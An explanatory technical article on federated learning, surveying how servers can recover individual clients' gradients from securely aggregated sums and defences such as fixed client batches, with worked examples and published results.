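# How an exact sum of gradients can expose individual clients, and why differential privacy is proposed as the remedy

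## The sum of gradients and what secure aggregation promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, which may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model and sends that change to a server, which combines the changes and sends out an improved model. The method dates from 2016, and Google has since used it on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and similar features (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

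The messages a client sends can still reveal its data, so many systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages. An exact sum can nevertheless be enough to work out what individual clients sent, especially when the server collects several sums. The usual proposed remedy is differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much any one client's contribution can affect what the server sees.

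### Gradients and their sum

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a long vector w. A keyboard model, for instance, takes the words typed so far and returns a probability for each possible next word. A loss function L measures how badly those predictions match what people typed. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

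In one round of training the server sends w to n clients. Client i holds a dataset D_i and computes its own gradient, g_i = ∇L(w, D_i). If the total loss is the sum of the clients' losses, its gradient is the sum of their gradients:

g = g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_n

The server then takes a step,

w_new = w − (η/n) · g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Hartmann and West (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning with Secret Gradient Descent*, write the same rule with one extra term, a regularizer, which depends only on w and so asks nothing of the clients. The sum g is all that the server needs from them.

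Deployed systems are slightly more complicated. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a phone keyboard, where a round might involve 10,000 phones out of 10 million, and phones with more text count for more. Each phone multiplies its average gradient by its number of training examples and appends that number as an extra entry, so the server can divide the sum of the weighted gradients by the total number of examples. Clients also often take several steps on their own data, then send the total change in the parameters, called an update. The server adds updates just as it adds gradients.

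Gradients need protection because they reveal information about the data used to compute them. In common keyboard models, each word in the vocabulary has at least one parameter whose gradient entry is non-zero only if the client typed that word. The non-zero entries of a single phone's gradient therefore amount to a list of recently typed words. Researchers have also reconstructed whole training examples from gradients, an attack called gradient inversion.

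### What kind of server

How much a server can extract depends on whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious server follows it but tries to learn all it can from what it receives. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that such a server may store every message from every round, analyse them together, and pool its information with some clients, but may not redesign the model to make an attack easier. A malicious server also departs from the protocol, for example by sending altered models or lying about which clients have dropped out.

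Most secure aggregation protocols assume the weaker opponent, an honest-but-curious server. This opponent is realistic, since an operator that runs its software as published but keeps its logs fits the description.

### Masks that cancel

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked values. All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed number R, which means that only the remainder after division by R is kept. A uniformly random mask therefore makes the masked value uniformly random too, whatever the true value was.

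Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 7, 12 and 5, and R is 100, so only the last two digits matter. A and B agree on the mask 61, A and C on 38, and B and C on 85.

| Client | True value | Calculation | Value sent (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 + 61 + 38 = 106 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 12 − 61 + 85 = 36 | 36 |
| C | 5 | 5 − 38 − 85 = −118 | 82 |

The server adds 6, 36 and 82, gets 124, and keeps the remainder 24, which is 7 + 12 + 5.

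The server can learn nothing about the three values from the messages except that they sum to 24. Suppose it guesses that the values were 20, 1 and 3, which also add up to 24. Masks of 10, 76 and 45 would have turned those values into the same three messages. For any three values whose sum leaves the remainder 24, exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of masks produce the messages 6, 36 and 82, because the mask between A and B can be anything and determines the other two. No combination produces them from values whose sum leaves a different remainder. The messages are therefore equally compatible with every guess that fits the sum.

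Real gradients are vectors of decimals, so clients round the entries to integers and mask each entry separately. An "exact" sum is therefore exact up to that rounding. The modulus R must be larger than the largest possible sum, or the total would wrap round; for 1,024 clients with 16-bit entries, R must be about 67 million. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a faster protocol, reports that rounding does negligible harm to the model when the modulus is at least 2^32, a standard choice.

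Two additions make the scheme workable on phones. Exchanging full-length masks would multiply the traffic, so each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed and expands it into a mask with a pseudorandom generator. If a phone loses its connection after agreeing on masks, those masks would remain uncancelled in the other clients' messages. Each client therefore splits the key behind its masks into shares and distributes them among the others, so that any t of them can help the server rebuild the key and remove the uncancelled masks.

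That repair is unsafe if the missing phone was merely slow, because its masked vector may arrive after the server has rebuilt its masks, and the server could then remove them and read the vector. Each client therefore also adds a private mask that it shares with nobody in full. For any given client, the surviving clients help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the private mask, never both. The whole protocol adds a modest amount of data traffic. With 1,024 clients and vectors of about a million 16-bit entries, each client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its vector openly.

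### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical statement matches the example with three clients. Bonawitz and colleagues first note that vectors with uniformly random pairwise masks have the same distribution as random vectors constrained to add up to the true sum. They then prove a theorem about the full protocol by the standard method of simulation. An efficient algorithm, the simulator, receives the sum but not the individual inputs, and produces a fake record of everything the server would have seen. No efficient test can distinguish this record from the real one, so whatever the server could compute from the messages, it could also have computed from the sum alone.

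Elkordy and colleagues express the same idea in terms of mutual information, the amount that one random quantity tells about another. Write x for the clients' true updates and y for the encrypted ones. Given the sum of the updates, and whatever the colluding clients know, the guarantee is

I(y ; x | sum, colluders' information) = 0

With masks expanded from short seeds the zero holds only against attackers with realistic computing power, which is what the simulation theorem claims.

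Clients who collude with the server can subtract their own values from the total, which gives the server the sum over the remaining clients. The theorem for an honest-but-curious server requires fewer than t colluders. If t is set just above two thirds of n, the protocol withstands collusion by almost a third of the clients, and the sum still combines the values of at least a third of them. The simulator also receives the lists of clients who answered at each stage, so the theorem protects the values clients sent but does not hide who took part.

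Adding signatures and an extra consistency check to the protocol extends the proof to servers that break the aggregation rules, but it cannot stop a server from tampering with the model before the clients compute anything. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that such attacks succeed even when the aggregation is assumed to be perfectly secure.

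### What the guarantee leaves open

Secure aggregation does not limit how much the sum itself reveals. Suppose the server in the example had known beforehand that no client's value could exceed 8. A total of 24 would then have meant that all three values were exactly 8, and the server would have learned each client's value even though the masks worked correctly.

The protocol's designers acknowledged that secure aggregation does not hide what the sum itself reveals. A 2016 workshop abstract on the same design, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, excludes from its guarantee whatever "is learnable from the aggregate value itself". In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Bonawitz and colleagues write that secure aggregation may suffice for some applications while others need more, and they suggest combining it with differential privacy. Hartmann and West describe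 the same limit in a different protocol. Their clients hide each gradient under random vectors and send those vectors separately through the anonymity network Tor, so that the server can cancel the noise in the total without knowing whose it was. Singling out one client's gradient would require solving a hard computational problem, but the server still learns the exact sum, and they show by example that this can be enough to recover every client's gradient.

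The sum could also be kept from the server, since the clients are the ones who need the new model. *Secure Aggregation with an Oblivious Server* (2023) describes a protocol in which the server only passes messages along while the clients compute the total. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, argue that this suits collaborations between hospitals or financial firms, where the partners know each other and the server is the greater risk. The sum is still just as revealing to anyone who sees it. Under the update rule above, anyone who holds two successive models, η and n can compute g as (n/η) · (w − w_new).

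### Gradients, data and names

"Revealing" can mean several things here, and an attack may achieve one without the others. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these meanings and presents an attack that targets all of them.

An attacker may want to recover a client's gradient g_i from the sum g, or from several such sums. This is called disaggregation, and it is an algebra problem in which the clients' vectors are the unknowns and the sums are the equations. An attacker who succeeds has the gradient that secure aggregation was meant to hide, but not yet the training data behind it, such as a sentence or a photograph.

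The attacker may instead want the data from which a client computed its gradient. They can use inversion to reconstruct whole examples, or membership inference to determine only whether a particular record was in the dataset. Both are easier on a single gradient than on a sum over hundreds of clients, so disaggregating the sum first is very useful, though not always necessary. For example, if the keyboard model's sum has a non-zero entry for a rare word, the server can tell that someone in that round typed the word without separating anyone's gradient from the rest.

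In that case, the server cannot link the data to a named client. Bonawitz and colleagues argue for the protocol partly on the grounds that the server may learn that one or more users wrote a given word, "but not which users". The server would be in a similar position if it learned that the three values in the example were 5, 7 and 12, but not which client held each. How much this anonymity protects clients depends on the data, because a home address, unlike a common word, identifies its owner even if the server cannot match it to a device.

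### Where secure aggregation is in use

The term "secure aggregation" is older than federated learning. It comes from networks of wireless sensors, and engineers later applied it to smart electricity meters, where a utility needs a neighbourhood's total consumption but not each household's. The largest deployments in federated learning are Google's. By 2023, Google was using secure aggregation, with noise added by the phones, to train Smart Text Selection, the Android feature that predicts how much text a user means to select. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) describe this system in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* and explain that the noise is there because secure aggregation alone does not guarantee that a sum reveals nothing unique to one person.

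Google has since moved its Android keyboard to a system in which phones upload encrypted training data, and trusted execution environments compute the gradients, sum them and add the noise. These environments are processors that isolate a computation from the machine's operator. Daly and colleagues report that keyboard models trained this way need less noise than before. For statistics about how its software performs, Google is instead extending the cryptographic approach. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, explain that the older protocols spread slowly because phones had to stay online through several exchanges of messages. Their new protocol needs only one message from each phone and runs inside trusted hardware as a further layer of defence. It is intended for SafetyCore, the Android service behind on-device safety warnings.

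Other companies compute sums in different ways. Apple has split aggregation between two servers, according to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), and Meta has built a system that adds up phones' updates inside trusted hardware. In medicine, secure aggregation is at the proposal stage. One proposal is *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026). Another, *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), uses it to combine results across institutions and separately tests whether the combined result reveals who the donors were, since hiding the intermediate messages does not ensure that the result protects them.

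The privacy of a system that releases exact sums therefore depends only partly on the strength of its cryptography. It also depends on when a sum, or a series of sums, determines its parts, and on how adding noise changes this.

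## Recovering one client's gradient when the server knows who took part

The simplest way to isolate one client's value is to subtract one sum from another. The three clients from the masking example, now numbered 1, 2 and 3, have the values 7, 12 and 5. All three take part in one round, and the server receives 24. In the next round client 3 is offline, and the server receives 19 from clients 1 and 2. If those two still hold the same values, client 3's value must be 24 − 19 = 5. Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, use this trick, known as differencing, to show how a server can learn a client's value even when the protocol works perfectly in every round.

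Some protocols come with a proof of "multi-round security" that does not rule out differencing, which needs only each round's sum. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, clients use fresh pseudorandom values in each round, so the servers learn nothing beyond these sums by comparing messages from different rounds. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks on federated learning, accordingly limits the guarantee of secure aggregation to single rounds. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives the same warning for centres that jointly train models on brain signals.

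The server has to know who took part in each round to subtract the right sums. It usually does, because it selects the clients. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) therefore assume this knowledge in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*. A server without a record of who took part can sometimes reconstruct it.

### Sums as equations

Suppose the server has collected sums from R rounds, drawing on N clients in all, and each gradient has d entries. The participation matrix P has R rows and N columns, with a 1 where a client took part in a round and a 0 where it did not. Let the clients' gradients be the rows x_1, ..., x_N of a matrix X, and the sums the rows y_1, ..., y_R of a matrix G. If every client's gradient stays the same throughout, then

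G = PX

Lam and colleagues write the problem in this form and note that a server that knows P can solve it by simple linear regression.

The server can multiply each round's sum by a number of its choice and add up the results. With these multipliers in a vector z, the total is zᵀG = (zᵀP)X, where ᵀ turns a column into a row. The entries of zᵀP are the weights with which the clients' gradients enter the total. Client i's gradient comes out alone if

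zᵀP = e_iᵀ

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Differencing is the case z = (1, −1), because the row (1, 1, 1) minus the row (1, 1, 0) is (0, 0, 1).

Longer combinations work where no single subtraction does. So and colleagues give an example with three rounds, each with two of the three clients:

| Round | Who took part | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clients 1 and 2 | y_1 = 7 + 12 = 19 |
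| 2 | clients 2 and 3 | y_2 = 12 + 5 = 17 |
| 3 | clients 1 and 3 | y_3 = 7 + 5 = 12 |

Subtracting y_2 from y_1 cancels client 2 and leaves x_1 − x_3 = 2. Adding y_3 cancels client 3 and leaves 2x_1 = 14. Hence

x_1 = (y_1 − y_2 + y_3)/2 = (19 − 17 + 12)/2 = 7

and similar combinations give 12 for client 2 and 5 for client 3. A real gradient may have millions of entries, but the multipliers ½, −½ and ½ work for every one of them. If clients weight their gradients by their number of training examples and append that number, the server recovers the number as well and can divide by it.

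The condition is also necessary if the gradient entries can be any real numbers. If no z isolates client i, there is a vector v with Pv = 0 whose i-th entry is not zero. Changing every client's gradient in proportion to its entry in v leaves all the sums unchanged, so the sums are compatible with any gradient for client i. Suppose the server has sums for the client pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 4}. Raising the values of clients 1 and 3 by ten and lowering those of clients 2 and 4 by ten leaves all four sums the same. The server has as many equations as unknowns but still cannot determine any client's value. If clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one more round, subtracting the sum for {1, 2} from the new sum gives client 3's value, and the other three values follow.

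Database researchers met this problem decades earlier. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, studied how to answer queries about totals without letting any sequence of answers reveal one person's record. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, describe the resulting scheme, Audit Expert. It keeps a matrix of the totals a user has already received and refuses a new one if some combination of the rows would then equal a vector with a single 1, which would isolate one person's record. In their example, the scores of the students from New York add up to 165 and those of the computer science students to 236. The two groups differ by one student, whose score must be 71. A database can refuse the second query, but in federated learning the server both chooses the queries and receives the answers, so someone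 else would have to do the auditing.

Even an auditor that applied the condition strictly could miss a disclosure. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give the equations x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Over the real numbers, these equations don't determine any of the four values. But if each value must be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and w = z = 1. Secure aggregation works with integers in a known range, so a server may be able to work out values that linear algebra alone would leave undetermined.

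### How long random selection lasts

Servers commonly choose each round's clients at random, and over enough rounds this tends to expose everybody. So and colleagues consider a server that picks n of the N clients uniformly at random in each round, where n and N − n are both at least a fixed fraction of N. If the clients' models do not change, then after N rounds the server can recover every individual model with probability at least

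1 − 2e^(−c′N)

where c′ is a positive constant that depends on the fraction. (In their set-up clients send whole updated models, but the algebra is the same as for gradients.) The proof relies on a result about random matrices. A square matrix of zeros and ones, with n ones placed at random in each row, almost always has full rank, which means that no row is a combination of the others. Such a P has an inverse, and row i of the inverse is exactly the z that isolates client i.

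Because the theorem gives no value for c′, it does not show how likely recovery is for, say, 50 clients. So and colleagues also treat a slightly different rule, under which each client joins a round independently with probability t, and there the bound is more informative. For t below one half, the chance that the server fails to recover everyone after N rounds is at most about

2N(1 − t)^N + N(N − 1)(t² + (1 − t)²)^N

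The first term covers the chance that a round is empty or a client never takes part, and the second covers the chance that two rounds have the same participants or two clients took part in exactly the same rounds. With 100 clients and t = 0.1, the two terms add up to about half of one per cent. In a simulation with 120 clients and 12 per round, So and colleagues found that the server could isolate an individual client after almost 120 rounds.

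A consortium of 20 hospitals completes N rounds quickly, but a keyboard model trained on 10 million phones does not. R sums cannot determine more than R unknown gradients, so recovering every phone's gradient would take at least 10 million rounds. The server could recover a single phone's gradient much sooner, but only if the participants in some set of rounds overlapped so that combining the sums cancelled every other phone's gradient, which is very unlikely when the server draws 10,000 phones at random each round.

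### Clients who help the server

So and colleagues' theorem concerns a server acting alone. Clients who collude with it tell it their own gradients, and their columns of P then no longer multiply unknowns. Let C stand for the colluders and H for the honest clients. The server can move the colluders' part to the other side,

G − P_C X_C = P_H X_H

and now needs only a z for which zᵀP_H = e_iᵀ. Any z that isolated an honest client before still does so, and new ones may appear.

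In the example with the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 4}, the four sums did not determine any client's value. If client 1 colludes with the server, the server can subtract client 1's value from the two sums that contain it and learn the values of clients 2 and 4. It can then find the value of client 3, even though client 3 never took part in a round with client 1.

If n − 1 of the n clients in a round collude, P_H has only one column, and a single sum reveals the remaining client's gradient. The gradients need not stay the same across rounds, because the colluders know what they sent in that round.

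### When gradients change between rounds

Every attack here that combines rounds has the same weak point: it assumes that gradients stay fixed. In ordinary training the server changes the model after each round, so clients compute their next gradients at a different w, and they may also use a different random sample of their data. R rounds with n participants each then involve Rn unknown gradients but only R sums. Further rounds do not help, because each adds n unknowns and only one equation.

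The three-round example shows what goes wrong. Write x_i(r) for client i's gradient in round r. The combination that used to return x_1 now gives

(y_1 − y_2 + y_3)/2 = [x_1(1) + x_1(3)]/2 + [x_2(1) − x_2(2)]/2 + [x_3(3) − x_3(2)]/2

The result is the average of client 1's two gradients plus half of the changes in the other clients' gradients. If client 2's value drops from 12 to 9 after the first round, y_2 is 14 and the server computes 8.5 for client 1 instead of 7. Noise deliberately added to the sums would affect the result in the same way.

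Gradients hardly change between rounds once training has nearly converged, and they do not change at all if the server sends out the same model again and each client uses all of its unchanged data. Lam and colleagues assume that the server can hold the model fixed, which goes beyond what an honest-but-curious server does. According to So and colleagues, unchanging models are the worst case for privacy, and clients are better protected when their models change. *SRATTA* (2023), which attacks secure aggregation in a different way, also notes that earlier disaggregation work relied on constant or almost constant updates.

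So and colleagues did test their attack on models that were still changing a little. They trained an image classifier with 40 clients, 8 per round, and waited until round 260, when it had largely converged. From the next 40 sums they estimated the individual models by least squares, which finds the X that comes closest to satisfying all the equations:

X̂ = (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀG

The average squared error was 0.00172 of the squared length of a client's model, so the estimate was off by roughly 4% of the model's length. But the server already had the global model, and near convergence each client's model differs from it only slightly, so an error of this size could be as large as the client's entire update. The experiment therefore does not show how well the server could recover the gradients themselves.

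Kerkouche and colleagues studied a passive server in a setting where clients' updates change throughout training. They treated each update as the client's average plus random variation and used least squares to estimate the averages. In one test, they used these estimates to try to identify five clients who were sabotaging the training by moving the model up the gradient instead of down. The F1 score, which reaches 100% only if the server flags all the saboteurs and nobody else, was 100% with 50 clients, 69% with 100 and 21% with 200.

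Estimating a whole vector introduces an error in every entry, and these errors can add up. Kerkouche and colleagues' own method, PROLIN, avoids much of this error by estimating a single number per client. The server uses its own similar data to train a simple detector, for instance one that recognises updates from clients whose data include a certain image. The detector computes a weighted sum of an update's entries, so its score for the sum of several updates is the sum of their individual scores. The server can therefore estimate each client's score from the scores of the sums, without recovering the individual updates.

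PROLIN needs roughly twice as many rounds as there are clients. Across the scenarios with 50 clients, its lowest reported F1 score was 69%, compared with 56% for the method that estimates whole updates. The change in gradients from round to round therefore hides what a client sent in a particular round better than it hides facts that hold in every round, such as whether the client's data include a certain photograph.

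### Training in fixed batches

If two clients always take part in the same rounds, their columns of P are identical, so any combination of rounds gives them equal weight and cannot isolate either of them. One possible defence is therefore to have clients take part together. In the extreme version, every client takes part in every round, and the server only ever sees the sum over all clients. This might be practical for a few hospitals, but not for phones that go offline.

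So and colleagues' compromise, Multi-RoundSecAgg, divides the clients permanently into batches of T, and the server may select only whole batches. With eight clients in the batches {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and four clients per round, the server has six possible selections. However it combines the sums, the result has the form

a_1(x_1 + x_2) + a_2(x_3 + x_4) + a_3(x_5 + x_6) + a_4(x_7 + x_8)

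and the most it can isolate is the sum of one batch. A weaker rule would only require every combination to include at least T clients. That would permit 1000x_1 + x_2, which is almost the same as revealing x_1. So and colleagues prove that any schedule meeting the stricter requirement must consist of such batches, and that theirs allows the largest number of different selections when n is at most half of N.

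Protection then depends on T, which may be much smaller than the number of clients in a round. With 120 clients in batches of three, the server has only 40 batch sums to solve for, so 40 suitable rounds are enough to find them all if the gradients stay fixed.

Larger batches protect clients better but are harder to assemble, because a batch can take part only if all its members are online. If each client is offline with probability p, a batch of T clients is complete with probability (1 − p)^T. The server skips the round if fewer than n/T of the N/T batches are complete.

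The table shows the effect for 120 clients, with 12 per round. The averages follow from So and colleagues' formula with p = 0.3 and count skipped rounds as zero. The accuracies come from their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the data spread evenly and dropout rates between 10% and 50%.

| Batch size T | Possible selections | Average clients per round | Test accuracy |
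|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | about 10^16 | 12.0 | 64.6% |
| 3 | about 91,000 | 12.0 | 64.8% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 11.8 | 65.0% |
| 6 | 190 | 8.4 | 65.0% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.6 | 55.7% |

Batches of three or four barely reduce accuracy here, but with batches of twelve the server skips most rounds. When each client's images were all of one kind, accuracy was 47.9% with random selection that favoured the clients who had taken part least, 47.2% with batches of three, and 37.7% with batches of twelve.

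So and colleagues also prove a bound on how fast training converges, in which the number of rounds is multiplied by the average participation. At T = 6 in the table, training would need about 1.4 times as many rounds to reach the same bound, and at T = 12 nearly eight times as many. These factors are only a rough guide, because the proof assumes strongly convex loss functions and neural networks generally don't have them.

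In *When Secure Aggregation Falls Short*, Elmahallawy and Luo (2025) apply the same idea to satellites, which can reach a ground station only at certain times. Orbits are predictable, so they group satellites that will be in view together. In their simulation of 50 satellites, training took 1.67 hours without groups, 1.86 hours with groups of two and 4.56 hours with groups of six. Their claim that grouping reveals no information about any individual satellite's model is too strong, because the sum of two gradients still contains some information about each. In their tests, the server's reconstructed images kept getting worse as the groups grew from two to six, so groups of two had not hidden everything.

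Clients can also drop out in the middle of a round, whereas in So and colleagues' model they drop out before the server makes its selection. The masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues lets the server remove a missing client's masks and obtain the sum of the others. If client 2 dropped out mid-round, the server would receive a sum containing client 1 without its partner, and could use it to separate the two. A system with fixed batches therefore has to abandon such a round instead of computing the sum without the missing client.

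Collusion also weakens the batches. If one member colludes, the server can recover the sum of the other T − 1 clients' gradients. In a batch of two, a single colluder exposes its partner's gradient, and it has the same partner in every round because the batches are permanent. Elmahallawy and Luo allow for a server that colludes with some of the satellites, such as those of one vendor, yet they give the level of protection as the full group size L, when c colluders reduce it to L − c. A system therefore needs batches of five to keep at least three honest clients in every recoverable sum when up to two members of a batch may collude.

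## Recovering gradients when the participation record is hidden

Without the participation matrix P, an attacker cannot tell which sums to combine. The server normally has P because it selects the clients, but someone who has gained access only to its stored sums may not. In 2021, Lam and colleagues showed that such an attacker can sometimes reconstruct P from the sums and routine statistics on how often each device trained.

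### What the sums reveal about the record

If each client's gradient stays fixed, G = PX still holds, but now both P and X are unknown. The attack begins with combinations of rounds whose sums cancel out. Suppose the multipliers z give

zᵀG = (zᵀP)X = 0

If no client's gradient is a weighted sum of the others', which is usual when gradients have far more entries than there are clients, then any vector z that cancels the sums (zᵀG = 0) also satisfies zᵀP = 0, so it is orthogonal to every column of P. These vectors z form the null space of Gᵀ, and the vectors orthogonal to all of them form the column space of G. Every column of P therefore lies in the column space of G.

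Suppose three clients take part in four rounds, as the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} and then all together. The attacker sees only four sums, but notices that y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = 2y_4. If a client's column is (a, b, c, d), it must obey the same rule:

a + b + c = 2d

Since the entries can only be 0 or 1, the only nonzero solutions are (1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), which are exactly the columns of P. The attacker now knows the whole record except which column belongs to which client.

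In larger problems, the tests can accept a column that belongs to no client. If two clients are never in the same round, the sum of their columns also consists of zeros and ones and passes every test. When a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, about one pair in six never takes part in the same round.

The search is also enormous, because a column with 200 entries has about 10^60 possible values. Finding a column of zeros and ones in the column space is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. According to Lam and colleagues, the 2013 method they built on could handle only problems of size 30 or so.

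### Counts from device analytics

Companies that train models on people's phones monitor the phones to make sure training does not drain the battery or slow them down. Google's system logged, among other things, how often devices trained and how much memory they used, according to a 2019 description that Lam and colleagues cite. These logs contained no personally identifiable information. But if the server can tell how often the same device trained over successive periods, it can use those counts to narrow down the possibilities for that device's column.

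For example, the server may know that a device trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. For client i, such facts form the equations

C_i p_i = c_i

where each row of C_i has ones in the rounds of one period, or window, and c_i lists the counts. If devices report the exact time of each training session, the server may be able to read P directly.

Counts help with all three difficulties. First, they help the attacker match columns to clients. In the example with three clients, client 2 trained twice in the first two rounds and the others once each, so client 2's column must be (1, 1, 0, 1). Clients 1 and 3 have the same counts in both halves of the record, so the attacker still cannot tell them apart. Second, counts let the attacker rule out the columns of non-existent clients, whose counts are the totals for two real clients and so are too high for either. Third, counts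 reduce the number of columns to search. If a client trained once in each of 20 windows of ten rounds, its column has 10^20 possible values instead of 10^60, and the equations from the null space narrow these down further.

### The algorithm

Clients that train on random batches send slightly different updates in each round even if the model stays the same. Lam and colleagues treat these differences as noise, so that G = PX + noise, where each row of X is now a client's average update.

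1. Remove some of the noise. A singular value decomposition writes G as a sum of simple matrices in order of size. PX needs at most N of them, one per client, so the algorithm keeps the N largest and discards the rest.
2. Find each client's column. With the vectors of the null space as the rows of a matrix K, the algorithm looks for the column p_i of zeros and ones that minimises ‖K p_i‖² and satisfies C_i p_i = c_i. This is an integer program, a type of problem for which commercial solvers exist, and the programs for different clients can run in parallel.
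3. Assemble the columns into P and estimate X by least squares, as a server that knew P from the start would do.

The solver can sometimes prove that only one column achieves the minimum. That column must be the true one if there is no noise, but noise can make a wrong column fit best.

### How many rounds it takes

With R rounds and N clients, the null space usually has R − N dimensions, so each round beyond N adds an equation that every column of P must satisfy. With N rounds or fewer, there are usually no such equations, and the sums give no information about P. An attacker cannot recover all the gradients when there are fewer rounds than clients, because there would be too few sums even if the attacker knew P.

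Lam and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random numbers in place of gradients, with 10% of clients in each round, counts for every ten rounds and no noise. For 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 clients, it recovered all of P from twice as many rounds as there were clients. For the three larger groups, it recovered nothing when the two numbers were equal. An attacker who knows P would almost always succeed with N rounds, so hiding the record at most doubled the number of rounds needed here. (One of their tables gives near-perfect recovery for 512 and 1,024 clients from 200 rounds of real updates. The number of rounds is presumably a misprint, because it contradicts both the algebra and their other results.)

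Less detailed counts make the attack harder, but more rounds can make up for this. The table shows how much of P the algorithm recovered for 256 clients, with a limit of ten minutes per column.

| Rounds | Counts every 10 rounds | Every 20 | Every 40 | Every 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 512 | 100% | 94% | 27% | 2% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
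| 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The drop in the last row comes from the time limit, since longer columns take longer to find. With 1,024 rounds and counts every ten rounds, the algorithm still recovered 99% of P after the researchers deleted 70% of the counts. It also worked when the counts were typically wrong by about one. One of the defences they suggest is to collect fewer analytics, but the reduction would therefore have to be large to stop a patient attacker.

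Larger rounds are a bigger obstacle. With 1,024 clients and 20% of them in each round, full recovery required 5,120 rounds and a time limit of an hour per column. With 40% in each round, the algorithm recovered nothing, even with that many rounds and the same time limit.

### Tests with a frozen model

Lam and colleagues then used real updates from LeNet, a small neural network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. There were 100 clients and 200 rounds, with 10% participation and a count of each client's participation every ten rounds. Each client had 64 or 128 images and went through them between 1 and 64 times, in batches of 8, 16 or 32, before sending its update. The server sent out the same model in every round, so a client's updates differed between rounds only because its batches were random.

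The algorithm recovered all of P in all 42 of these settings. It was less reliable when each client trained on a random 90% of its images in each round. In the worst case, with 64 images in batches of eight, it recovered only 6% of P after one pass through the data, but 97% after four passes.

The researchers ran gradient inversion on both separated and summed gradients to measure how much separation helps an attacker. They scored the reconstructed images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. Inverting one client's gradient gave 36.5 dB, compared with 18.8 dB for a sum over two clients, 13.9 dB for four and 6.1 dB for 32. The typical pixel error is about 1.5% of the full brightness range at 36.5 dB and about half the range at 6.1 dB, where little of the picture remains.

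These figures come from an easy case, with a simpler network and one CIFAR-100 image per client, and they cover only the reconstruction closest to a real image. When each client had 64 images and took several training steps, the attack reached 18.6 dB from a disaggregated update and 13.3 dB from a sum over ten clients. One client's update from a single round gave only 16.0 dB, possibly because disaggregation averages a client's updates over many rounds, which removes some of the randomness.

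### When the server follows the protocol

An honest-but-curious server would not freeze the model, but Lam and colleagues argue that an attacker inside a company might be able to delay its updates. In an appendix, they also test a server that follows the protocol and updates the model after every round.

With a learning rate of 0.001, the outcome depended closely on how many training steps each client took per round, which is the number of images times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. Sorting their 36 settings by this number gives a simple pattern:

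| Training steps per client and round | Share of P recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

Taking more steps or raising the learning rate moves the model further between rounds, so the clients' updates change more. The attack typically failed at a learning rate of 0.01, even with few passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 tests with a frozen model used this same rate. The attack by an honest-but-curious server therefore works only when training is slow enough for updates to stay nearly constant over hundreds of rounds.

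The method does not work against small groups of organisations that all take part in every round, as in *SRATTA*, because every client then has the same column.

### Hidden subset sums

Cryptographers had studied a similar problem since the 1990s. In the hidden subset sum problem, an attacker knows a vector h and a modulus Q such that

h = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + ... + a_N x_N (mod Q)

and has to find both the secret numbers x_i and the secret vectors a_i, whose entries are all 0 or 1. If each x_i is itself a vector, this is G = PX in whole-number arithmetic.

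Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, describe the standard attack, which Nguyen and Stern published in 1999. It needs no counts. It relies on lattice reduction, a way of finding short vectors among all the whole-number combinations of a given set of vectors. The attacker first looks for short vectors z with zᵀh = 0 (mod Q), which means that

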